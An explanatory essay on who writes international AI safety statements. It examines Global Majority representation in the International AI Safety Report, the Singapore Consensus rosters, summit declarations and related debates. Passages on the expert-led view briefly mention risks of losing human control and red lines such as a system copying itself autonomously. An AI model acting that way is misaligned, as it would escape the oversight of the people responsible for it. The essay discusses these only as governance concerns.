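# Who Defines Safe AI: Global Majority Researchers in International Statements and Consultations

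## What the consultations decide and what representation means

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments, scientists and companies have tried to agree internationally on which harms the field covers, through summit declarations, scientific reports, open letters and a network of government testing bodies. Most of the people who write these texts work in a few countries. People disagree about whether that changes what the texts contain, and about who else should take part.

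A small study of medical advice in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and the Sahel, illustrates what is at stake. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, wrote twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis and put them to six language models in English and Hausa. Five were small models that run on ordinary computers without an internet connection, and the sixth was a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Two Hausa speakers independently scored the 128 answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines: 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one, and −1 for a harmful one. In one question, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment. The guidelines require six months, and stopping early promotes drug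 resistance, so a "yes" scores −1. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the frontier model averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa.

Neither of the study's raters was a clinician, and they agreed poorly on which answers were harmful. The share of the small models' Hausa answers labelled harmful was 38% in the raw labels and 25% after the authors settled the disagreements with a rule they wrote after the rating. The gap in correctness between the small models and the frontier model is more reliable, because the second rater, working blind, found the same gap.

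Hausa has safety tests, but they would probably not have caught this. *LSR* (2026) and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) both examine how well models refuse harmful requests in Hausa and other African languages, and both found much weaker safeguards than in English. But a parent who asks how to treat a feverish child is not making a harmful request, and a refusal would not help. Annotators for *AfriGuard* (2026), another test for African languages, label an item unsafe if it "enables harm" and judge it by "intent, not topic", so the parent's question would count as benign if it were included at all. Gabriel and colleagues call refusal-based tests "structurally blind" to a fluent, confident, wrong answer.

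Better models may not remove the need for a wider definition of safety, even though the frontier model did well. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and used another AI model to score the answers. Roughly one in five came out as high-risk, and the share rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The AI judge applied a rubric that measures risk, not injuries, and the volunteers were not a representative sample. The study also included no users from rich countries, so it cannot show whether people in these four countries get worse advice than anyone else. However, its data come from ordinary use, which tests built on invented cases do not capture.

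### Two senses of safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing severe harm from highly capable general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task). The usual examples are help with building weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the system. In the broad sense, it means preventing any serious harm from AI in use, including discrimination, surveillance, harm to workers and bad medical advice in Hausa. Sengupta (2026) compares the two in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* and associates the broad sense with civil society organisations, digital rights advocates and governments of developing countries.

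A series of documents can move from one sense towards the other. The first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The stated reasons were that uncertainty is greatest there and that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, were to consider the broader concerns. This division of labour is sensible provided those bodies do address the broader concerns.

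The boundary is also unclear. The 2026 edition has a section on unreliable systems that give misleading advice, and it reports that models do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. The Hausa failure could belong in that section, but the edition focuses on the most capable systems, and five of the six models in the Hausa study were far from the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of scientists, officials and companies, has a similarly unclear scope. It excludes policy research and single-purpose systems such as self-driving cars, yet it includes psychological harm to chatbot users and AI-made sexual abuse imagery. It lists safety tests that work across many languages as an unsolved problem, in one bullet point.

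### From a definition to a rule

Britain's AI Safety Institute, the first publicly funded body of its kind, is the clearest example of a definition limiting what gets tested. When it was founded in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave it a remit that ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent later reported. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said in the same release that the institute's work would not change, and the institute's chair said its focus had been on security from the start. The announcement may therefore have formalized existing practice more than it changed it, but bias is now outside the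 institute's stated focus.

Developers use test results to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, the level of measured danger at which they have to act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, such assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Harms that nobody measures can't trigger a threshold, and even those that are measured may be classed as something other than a safety risk. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, reported for the first time how much less accurate the model was in some low-resource languages, those with little digital text to train on, than in English. The company listed this result under capabilities, alongside coding and mathematics.

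The links to funding and law are weaker. The Singapore organisers hoped that their consensus would "inform research funding", but this does not show that any grants followed. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025. Most such practices remain voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into legal requirements, which makes the wording more important. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for the effects of widespread deployment, such as lost jobs, but companies in Europe are bound only by the meaning in the EU's AI Act, which is large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

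### Five kinds of process

Several kinds of process produce these definitions, and they give outsiders different ways to take part. In an expert statement, individuals draft a short text and collect signatures, as with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the 2025 session of the UN General Assembly. In a scientific assessment, a chair and a writing team produce a long review of evidence, with outside reviewers; the International AI Safety Report is the best known. States negotiate and sign a government declaration, usually at a summit. In a network of testing institutes, the government bodies that examine advanced models work out shared testing methods, and so decide, less visibly, what to test for. In a public consultation, a government, international body or company publishes questions or a draft and invites anyone to respond.

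Real cases straddle these types. The Singapore Consensus is part assessment and part expert statement, and both governments and companies signed the Paris Call of November 2026. The main events so far, with dates for the summits, institutes and UN bodies largely from Sengupta, are these:

- November 2023: Governments met at Bletchley Park for the first global summit on AI safety and signed the Bletchley Declaration. Britain founded its institute the same month.
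- May 2024: At a second summit, in Seoul, nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya was the only African member.
- January 2025: The first International AI Safety Report came out.
- February 2025: At a summit in Paris, 58 countries signed a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Britain renamed its institute three days later.
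- April 2025: Researchers and officials met in Singapore to agree on research priorities, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed in May.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- December 2025: The network of institutes became the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
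- February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report came out, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- May 2026: A second Singapore meeting took place, and the updated consensus followed in the summer.
- July 2026: The UN panel issued its preliminary report, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates to the first of the month.
- November 2026: The French presidency published Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on the ninth. The Dutch government posted the text a day later as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported, along with a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth.

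During 2025, the British institute, its American counterpart and the network linking them dropped the word "safety" from their names. The word returned in the title of the Paris Call.

### Who belongs to the Global Majority

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Oceania, Latin America and the Caribbean that have a history of social and economic marginalisation and whose communities have been "racialized into ethnic minority groupings". The older term "Global South" covers mostly the same countries, but it labels them as developing and does not refer to race. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, use Global Majority for people and communities and Global South for states and institutions. They borrow from the educator Rosemary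 Campbell-Stephens, whose definition includes people who are Black, Asian, Brown, of dual heritage or indigenous to the Global South, wherever they live.

A tally by institution would count Raji and Okolo's chapter on the Global Majority as American. Raji is a Nigerian lawyer studying for a doctorate at the University of Illinois, and Okolo runs an organisation in Washington.

China and Singapore are the hardest countries to classify. Okolo and Raji cover China in their survey of Asian policy, but they also call it a "notable exception" to the concentration of AI resources in the West, and they list Singapore among the Asian countries with the most AI talent and research. Both countries belong to the Global Majority by geography, but it is hard to call either marginal in AI. The steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus has fourteen members, of whom five work for Chinese organisations,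 three for Singaporean ones and six for North American ones. Counted by institution, the Global Majority supplies eight of the fourteen if it includes both countries and none if it excludes both. A figure for Global Majority participation therefore means little unless its source states how it classifies China and Singapore.

### Levels of influence

A list of names also doesn't show what the people on it were able to do. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American federal housing and urban programmes, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969). The ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation on the fourth rung and classed it as tokenism, because officials who ask for views remain free to ignore them.

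A shorter ladder suits international documents. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are attending the meeting, commenting on a draft, drafting, and deciding the scope or final text. It keeps Arnstein's principle that participation is a question of power but omits her two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, which concern officials trying to manage residents' opinions.

The International AI Safety Report shows how much can depend on the level of participation. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writing team, which had full discretion over the content, used reviewers' feedback "where appropriate". By this account, the panel's role was commenting. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks,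 Recommends Solutions*, a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), describes a panel that "shapes the scope of the report", which would put it on the top level. The two accounts may refer to different stages. Bengio writes in the foreword that the report was narrowed to emerging risks after "extensive consultation", but does not say with whom. The writers' own description is the better evidence of the panel's role in the text itself.

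Okolo and Raji draw the line between the second and third levels. They object to inviting countries to the sidelines of meetings, or to sign agreements "after they have been drafted", and they want Global Majority countries to help write the texts from the start. The levels describe only formal position, and a reviewer with a decisive objection can sometimes change a text more than a junior co-author can.

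### Four positions on who should take part

Some writers hold that the severe risks of advanced AI are the same technical problem everywhere, so the people with the most relevant expertise should write the texts, whatever their nationality. Others argue that the current definition of safe AI leaves out harms that Global Majority communities already suffer, and that members of those communities have to help set it. A third group would work through governments, with each state holding a seat and speaking for its own people. A fourth would put research capacity first, arguing that a country without enough researchers, computing power and money can do little with a seat.

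## Who has written and signed the main AI safety statements

Each of the four positions assumes something about who takes part now. Readers can check these assumptions because most of the documents name their contributors. Global Majority countries are often represented among the advisers and signatories, but very rarely among the writers.

### The International AI Safety Report

The advisory panel for the second edition had one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies). Not counting Singapore, nine of the 29 are in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico) or South and Southeast Asia (India, Indonesia and the Philippines). China and Singapore also had seats, as did Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which are harder to classify.

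The text's writers come from a much smaller area. Bengio, Clare and colleagues name 34 of them: the chair, two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Thirty-one have employers in Europe or North America, two are independent, and one, Kwan Yee Ng, works for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. None gave an affiliation in any of the nine countries.

People in roles further from the drafting came from more countries. The 24 senior advisers, whose role was between those of the panel and the writers, also reviewed the draft. Two of them work at Latin American universities (the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile) and two at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nearly all the others are in Europe or North America. The outside reviewers from civil society and industry were more varied, and included the African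 Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, the Indian software industry's association NASSCOM, and two African technology companies, Digital Umuganda and Qhala.

The panel was less complete than the list of countries suggests. The British government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* panel, updated on 4 July 2025, gives each member's name and post. Brazil, Chile, China and India had nominated academics, Kenya a deputy director from its ICT ministry, and Nigeria a technical adviser to a minister. Australia and the Philippines were still "awaiting nomination". The planning phase of the second edition ran from February to July 2025, so on this evidence those two countries, both credited in the final report, had no named member for most or all of it. The Australian government's summary of the report later named Liming Zhu, a research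 director at the national science agency, as Australia's representative.

The same notice lists an American member, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 report does not list the United States. Bengio has said the Americans commented on earlier versions but declined to put their name to the final one.

### The two Singapore meetings

*The Singapore Consensus* has the most detailed rosters, because it lists an institution beside almost every name. It reports more than 100 participants from 11 countries at the first meeting (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a Singaporean account, describes as gathering "the best global minds across geographies". For the second meeting, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

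The table classifies each person by where the first institution listed beside their name has its headquarters, so anyone at Google DeepMind counts as British and anyone at Microsoft as American. "Other contributors" excludes the committee members, the secretariat and the people who coordinated the writing.

| Where the institution is based | 2025 planning committee | 2025 other contributors | 2026 steering committee | 2026 other contributors |
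|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Europe | 5 | 62 | 6 | 36 |
| China | 2 | 13 | 5 | 14 |
| Singapore | 1 | 18 | 3 | 22 |
| Japan, South Korea, Australia | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| South Asia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gulf states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubtful | 0 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 8 | 101 | 14 | 94 |

The doubtful row could change the regional counts, mostly for 2026. In 2025 it contains an OECD official, an investor whose firm has no obvious base, and Nayat Sanchez-Pi, who listed both the French research institute Inria and its centre in Chile as affiliations. She is the only person on either roster with a link to Latin America. The 2026 row contains people with no institution beside their names, a UN official, and staff of organisations whose location is unclear, such as AI Safety Asia and Action Lab. The zeros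 for Africa and Latin America could therefore be off by one or two.

The share of ordinary contributors based in North America and Europe fell from 61% to 38%. Even if all 16 contributors whose location is uncertain in 2026 were based there, the share would still have fallen to 55%. But most of the places went to contributors from Singapore and China, or to people whose location is hard to determine. The two contributors from South Asia are Abhishek Aggarwal of India's IT ministry and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab.

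The committee changed in the same direction. All eight members from 2025 stayed on, and six joined them from countries already represented: three from Chinese organisations, two from Singaporean ones and one from an American one. The lead writers in 2026 were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. Casper and Mindermann had also coordinated the writing in 2025, alongside Max Tegmark of MIT and two officials from Singapore's media and technology regulator, so Galeev's appointment gave China a lead writer for the first time.

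The names are more concentrated than the number of countries suggests. Tsinghua University alone had eight people on the 2025 roster, including two on the committee. Africa, Latin America and South Asia together had at most one person on the roster.

The Singapore rosters also overlap heavily with the roster of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired the report and sat on both Singapore committees. Casper and Ng helped write the report and coordinate the 2026 consensus. One of the report's lead writers and two of its chapter leads were among the ordinary contributors in Singapore, and three of its senior advisers (Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) sat on the 2026 steering committee. Digital Futures Lab, one of the few Global Majority organisations involved, also reviewed the report. Adding the rosters together would therefore overstate how many people have shaped these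 texts.

### Measured against research output

Roughly half of the world's people live in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, and these numbers are tiny by comparison. A defender of the rosters could reply that a scientific document's roster should be compared with the population of researchers, not the general population.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compares 40 countries. The group searched a computer science bibliography for papers on AI safety. Of the papers from those countries, 28.8% came from China, 28.1% from the United States, about 2.4% from India (784 papers) and 0.8% from Brazil (277 papers).

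Judged by its share of papers, India had about as many of the 94 ordinary contributors in 2026 as one would expect, with two. It had none in 2025, when two or three would have matched its share. Singapore had 2.3% of the papers but 23% of the contributors, presumably because it was the host. The largest gap is China's. It had 15% of the ordinary contributors in 2026, though 36% of the steering committee, and only one of the International AI Safety Report's 34 writers, when nine or ten would match its share of papers.

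The search behind these figures covered privacy and data security as well as the risks that the International AI Safety Report focuses on. A narrower search might change China's share substantially.

 Publication counts also favour countries that already fund research, so they cannot settle who ought to be in the room.

### Who convenes, writes

The British AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, staffed the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, whose writers are mostly European and North American. Singapore's regulator supplied much of the staff for the Singapore Consensus. A report from the World Internet Conference, based in China, follows the same pattern with different countries.

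*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) came from a programme with co-leaders in Beijing and Cambridge. Its experts and contributors include a Brazilian professor, two members of Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and an official of the Arab ICT Organization, along with British, German and Russian academics. Most of the rest work for Chinese companies, universities and state bodies, and all 14 members of the writing group belong to organisations based in China. Moving the convenor out of the West shifted the writing to China but did little to include people from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and the few who took part were again outside the writing group.

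The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where senior scientists discuss extreme risks from AI, draw on an even smaller group. Zeng's index records which of its 40 countries took part in the meetings in Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The United States, Canada, Britain and China took part in all three, Switzerland and Singapore in two, and Ireland in one. The other 33 countries, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, took part in none.

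Open letters have drawn people from more countries. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the index, people from 29 of the 40 countries signed it. Ten of those countries, including Colombia and South Africa, appear in none of the index's other nine international activities. One signatory is enough to put a country on the list, and signing requires no travel or role in the drafting, so a country's inclusion can reflect very little involvement. It does show that researchers there were willing to sign a statement about safety in the narrow sense.

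### Which governments signed

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 (Werner, *Dozens of Countries Declare Cooperation on AI*, 2023). Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the African signatories. China signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul six months later, and signed again in Paris in 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy.

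AI developers also made voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit. In Zeng's index, these companies come from six of the 40 countries: the United States, Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

About twice as many governments signed the Paris statement as the Bletchley Declaration. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives more than 60 signatories and The Brussels Times gives 58, probably because the paper's total includes bodies such as the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States refused to sign. Britain cited national security and "global governance", according to Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). On the eve of the New Delhi summit's final statement in 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters he hoped more than 80 nations would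 endorse it, according to Common Dreams.

The lists of signatories grew from one summit to the next, but the subject was changing too. Bletchley hosted an AI Safety Summit, Paris an AI Action Summit and New Delhi an AI Impact Summit. When the French presidency returned to safety with the Paris Call of November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed, according to Stanciuc's report. Neither the United States nor China did. The longer lists are therefore not evidence of growing participation in decisions about severe risks.

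China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, on the principle that all countries should have an equal part in governing AI. About 40 states, mainly from the Global South, joined its workshops, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that no official list of them is public, so outsiders cannot check which states took part.

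### Six out of forty

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a widely repeated statistic from the index as showing that only six of 40 countries "have signed all five key international AI safety declarations and initiatives". The six are the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

The total of six depends heavily on which five are counted. Two are the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, and two come from summits on military AI, a different subject with its own politics. The fifth is the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes, which a country could attend but not sign. Canada misses the top group only because it did not join the second military text. Counting only Bletchley and Seoul raises the total to 20, including India, Indonesia and Chile.

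Of the 40 countries, 15 took part in none of the five. Six are in the Global Majority (Argentina, Colombia, Malaysia, Peru, South Africa and Thailand). Eight are European, including Belgium, Denmark and Poland, and the last is Russia. Seven of the eight European countries belong to the EU, which signed at Bletchley in its own right, so they were indirectly represented there. The six Global Majority countries had no equivalent. The sample also represents Africa poorly, since it includes only South Africa and omits the three African countries that signed at Bletchley.

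A second count, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh take from the 2024 final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, covers all 193 UN member states. Seven had joined all of seven recent governance initiatives, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number of countries without a meaningful voice at "over 100", and a speaker at a United Nations meeting in 2026 repeated the figure of 118. All three sources almost certainly rely on the same count. It predates the Paris and New Delhi summits, which many of the 118 countries may have joined.

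### Treaties and standards

Okolo and Raji also reviewed older, more formal instruments and found that participation varies greatly depending on which body is in charge. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, which has 194 member states, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The OECD's 2019 AI principles, which Okolo and Raji call the foremost multilateral principles on the subject, have nine Global Majority adherents. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are OECD members, while Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay are not. All but Egypt are in Latin America.

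Non-governmental texts can involve a broader range of countries. Okolo and Raji list experts and civil society groups from 20 Global Majority countries and territories, including Fiji and Comoros, at the 2018 conference that endorsed the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence. Regional texts have even broader support within their region. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. African governments therefore do sign documents about AI in large numbers, but few sign those that concern the most advanced systems.

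### What the lists leave out

None of these rosters lists people who declined an invitation, could not get a visa or could not pay for the flight. An absence can mean exclusion, refusal or lack of interest. The United States, for example, commented on drafts for months and was then missing from the list. The United Nations gives slightly more information about its scientific panel, whose 40 members were chosen from over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries.

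A person's name on a list of contributors does not prove that they agreed with the text. Song and colleagues state that contributors took part as individuals, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the views of any particular writer, adviser or supporting government. The lists also do not record who spoke. Aneja and Aggarwal appear in the same alphabetical list as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which does not show whether either of them changed the text.

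Signatory lists sometimes omit countries that influenced the text. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, opened for signature in September 2024. Okolo and Raji count 16 signatories as of July 2025, none of them from the Global Majority, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had taken part in negotiating and drafting it.

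## The case that safety is a shared technical problem for experts

The argument for leaving AI safety texts to experts is that some dangers from AI would reach every country, only a few organisations can cause or prevent them, and preventing them is technical work. This argument does not imply that researchers in Nairobi or Lima have little to offer.

### From shared danger to expertise

At the third International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists warned that loss of human control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". Gardels printed their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The governments at Bletchley had already agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". For example, a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen can start in one country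 and do its damage in another.

The power to prevent such harm is much more concentrated than the harm would be. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN scientific panel's preliminary report, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Venice scientists therefore aimed their proposals mainly at developers and the states that regulate them. A developer would have to show its own government that a system will not cross agreed red lines, such as copying itself autonomously or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. The developer would present a safety case, a structured argument that the design has a low probability of causing harm. Only people who know how these systems work and fail can judge whether such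 an argument is sound.

Gardels adds that commercial money and national security have put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only "disinterested scientists" with inside knowledge have the credibility to push back. His precedent is the Pugwash Conference, which began in 1957 with about thirty scientists from both sides of the Cold War and influenced several arms control treaties. It is a good precedent for the influence of small groups, although governments negotiated the treaties.

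The claim that these experts are disinterested is harder to defend, because people who know the technology from the inside have often worked for the companies that build it. One of the Venice participants, Ya-Qin Zhang, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Eleven contributors to the 2025 Singapore Consensus worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

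### What rivals can share

Companies and countries that compete on AI might still gain by sharing some of their safety work. In the 2025 Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues call this work "areas of mutual interest" and compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. They argue that an accident or attack would hurt everyone and that some safety advances give little competitive edge.

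For support, they cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which identifies four risks. Cooperation could make AI more dangerous everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. The table summarises how these risks apply to four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | What makes it easier to share | What could go wrong |
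|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system, such as how much computing power trained it | The checks can cover only facts that both sides already know | Inspectors may see other secrets, or a rival may build in a hidden flaw |
| Protocols: written standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident | They mostly record existing knowledge | States and companies may bend the standards to suit themselves |
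| Infrastructure: shared computers and testing software | Each country can interpret the others' results | The same equipment can help build dangerous systems |
| Evaluation: tests of what a model can do | Countries can build on one another's tests | Methods that draw out a model's best performance can also help a rival improve its own |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. They also cite a precedent for helping a rival out of self-interest. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

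The paper supports the claim of low cost better than the claim of mutual benefit, because it leaves the specific benefits to future work. Song and colleagues also cite it to support sharing "certain" risk evaluations, although evaluation is one of the two areas the paper rates as harder.

The case for starting with low-risk cooperation also supports a broader agenda than it is usually used to defend. Bucknall and colleagues note that testing a model's hacking ability may require sensitive information, while testing for false or biased content need not. They add that multilingual testing gains particularly from global cooperation because it takes knowledge of many languages and cultures. If rivals should begin with the research that is least risky to share, tests of medical advice in Hausa are a better starting point than tests of cyberattack. Those tests of medical advice would need clinicians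 who speak Hausa, few of whom work at frontier companies.

### Speed

Wide consultation is slow, and the Venice scientists warned that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in July 2026 after six months of consultations, and its second is due in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's estimate that the capacity of AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, their capacity would grow roughly three- to sixfold between the two sessions.

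A small group can write faster. The first Singapore Consensus came out within weeks of the meeting that produced it. But the next meeting was a year away, so the organisers could have consulted more widely in between without delaying anything. Speed is a much weaker reason for leaving a yearly research agenda to a few specialists than for letting them handle an emergency.

### A scope narrow enough for Washington and Beijing

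*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) makes the diplomatic case for focusing on a short list of dangers. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that "the bar for cooperation need not be high" because no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe. A shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. He supports a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, a light framework with common definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and collective responses. A compact that also covered surveillance or free expression would include subjects on which the two governments are far apart.

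Events in 2026 lend this some support. Participants at a July meeting doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September without American and Chinese cooperation on specific issues, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. That month the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

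A narrow scope doesn't guarantee agreement, however. The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report but not the second, although the second was narrower, so something other than scope must have influenced its decision. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter article, quotes Bengio as calling the refusal "largely symbolic".

The 2026 deals were also bargains between two governments. They are evidence that rivals can agree on a few specific dangers. But two governments can run an incident channel without a worldwide research agenda, and the channel's success would not show who should write such an agenda.

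### The stated scope of the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is more modest than its title suggests. Song and colleagues confine it to technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, and describe technical solutions as "necessary but not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. Researchers use many incompatible definitions, so the document defines its terms in a glossary, with "no claims whatsoever to these being better than other alternative definitions".

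Read literally, the document defines words for its own use and lists problems that engineers should work on. This partly answers the complaint that a few experts are deciding what safety means for everyone.

But its technical questions also involve political ones. The glossary defines validation as making sure that a system meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society", or, more simply, asking "did I build the right system?" A developer may need a product that sells in forty countries, while a user in one of them needs correct tuberculosis advice, and engineering methods can't determine whose need comes first. Risk thresholds raise the same difficulty. Song and colleagues give the example of a system that could substantially help someone carry out cyberattacks, which "may be considered an unacceptable risk". Experts can measure how much help the system gives, but whether the risk is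 unacceptable depends on what the people exposed to it are willing to bear.

### Safety as a global public good

The Venice scientists also called for the world to recognise AI safety as a "global public good". Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give examples of goods that fail one of these tests. Ocean fish are open to all, but each catch leaves fewer. A satellite network can serve many users at once, but its owner can shut some out. A stable climate passes both tests, and so would protection from an AI catastrophe. If research in California prevented one, Peru would benefit whether or not it had helped pay for the research.

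This also explains why companies may invest too little in safety. A developer pays the whole cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit, and everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to pay. This is a good argument for public funding and international coordination.

Who has to take part depends on how the good is produced, and Blomquist and colleagues describe several possibilities:

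- **Single best shot:** One breakthrough, such as a reliable way to prove how a model will behave, could protect everyone. It makes sense to concentrate money on the strongest researchers and then distribute the result.
- **Weakest link:** Protection is only as good as the least protected place, as with disease surveillance. Every country that develops or uses AI then needs basic safety and monitoring capabilities.
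- **Aggregate effort:** Protection depends on adding up many contributions, as with the phasing out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Broad participation matters, partly because developers might otherwise move to places with looser rules.

The expert position fits the best-shot case well and the other two badly. But its first premise, that the dangers cross every border, is a reason to worry about weak links.

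People who call AI safety a global public good also disagree about what that good is. Blomquist and colleagues compare several international statements and find that the Venice scientists stress safety protocols and verification, the Manhattan Declaration of the same month stresses shared scientific knowledge, and a Chinese working report stresses the ability to govern AI. Two governments could therefore both use the term and fund different things.

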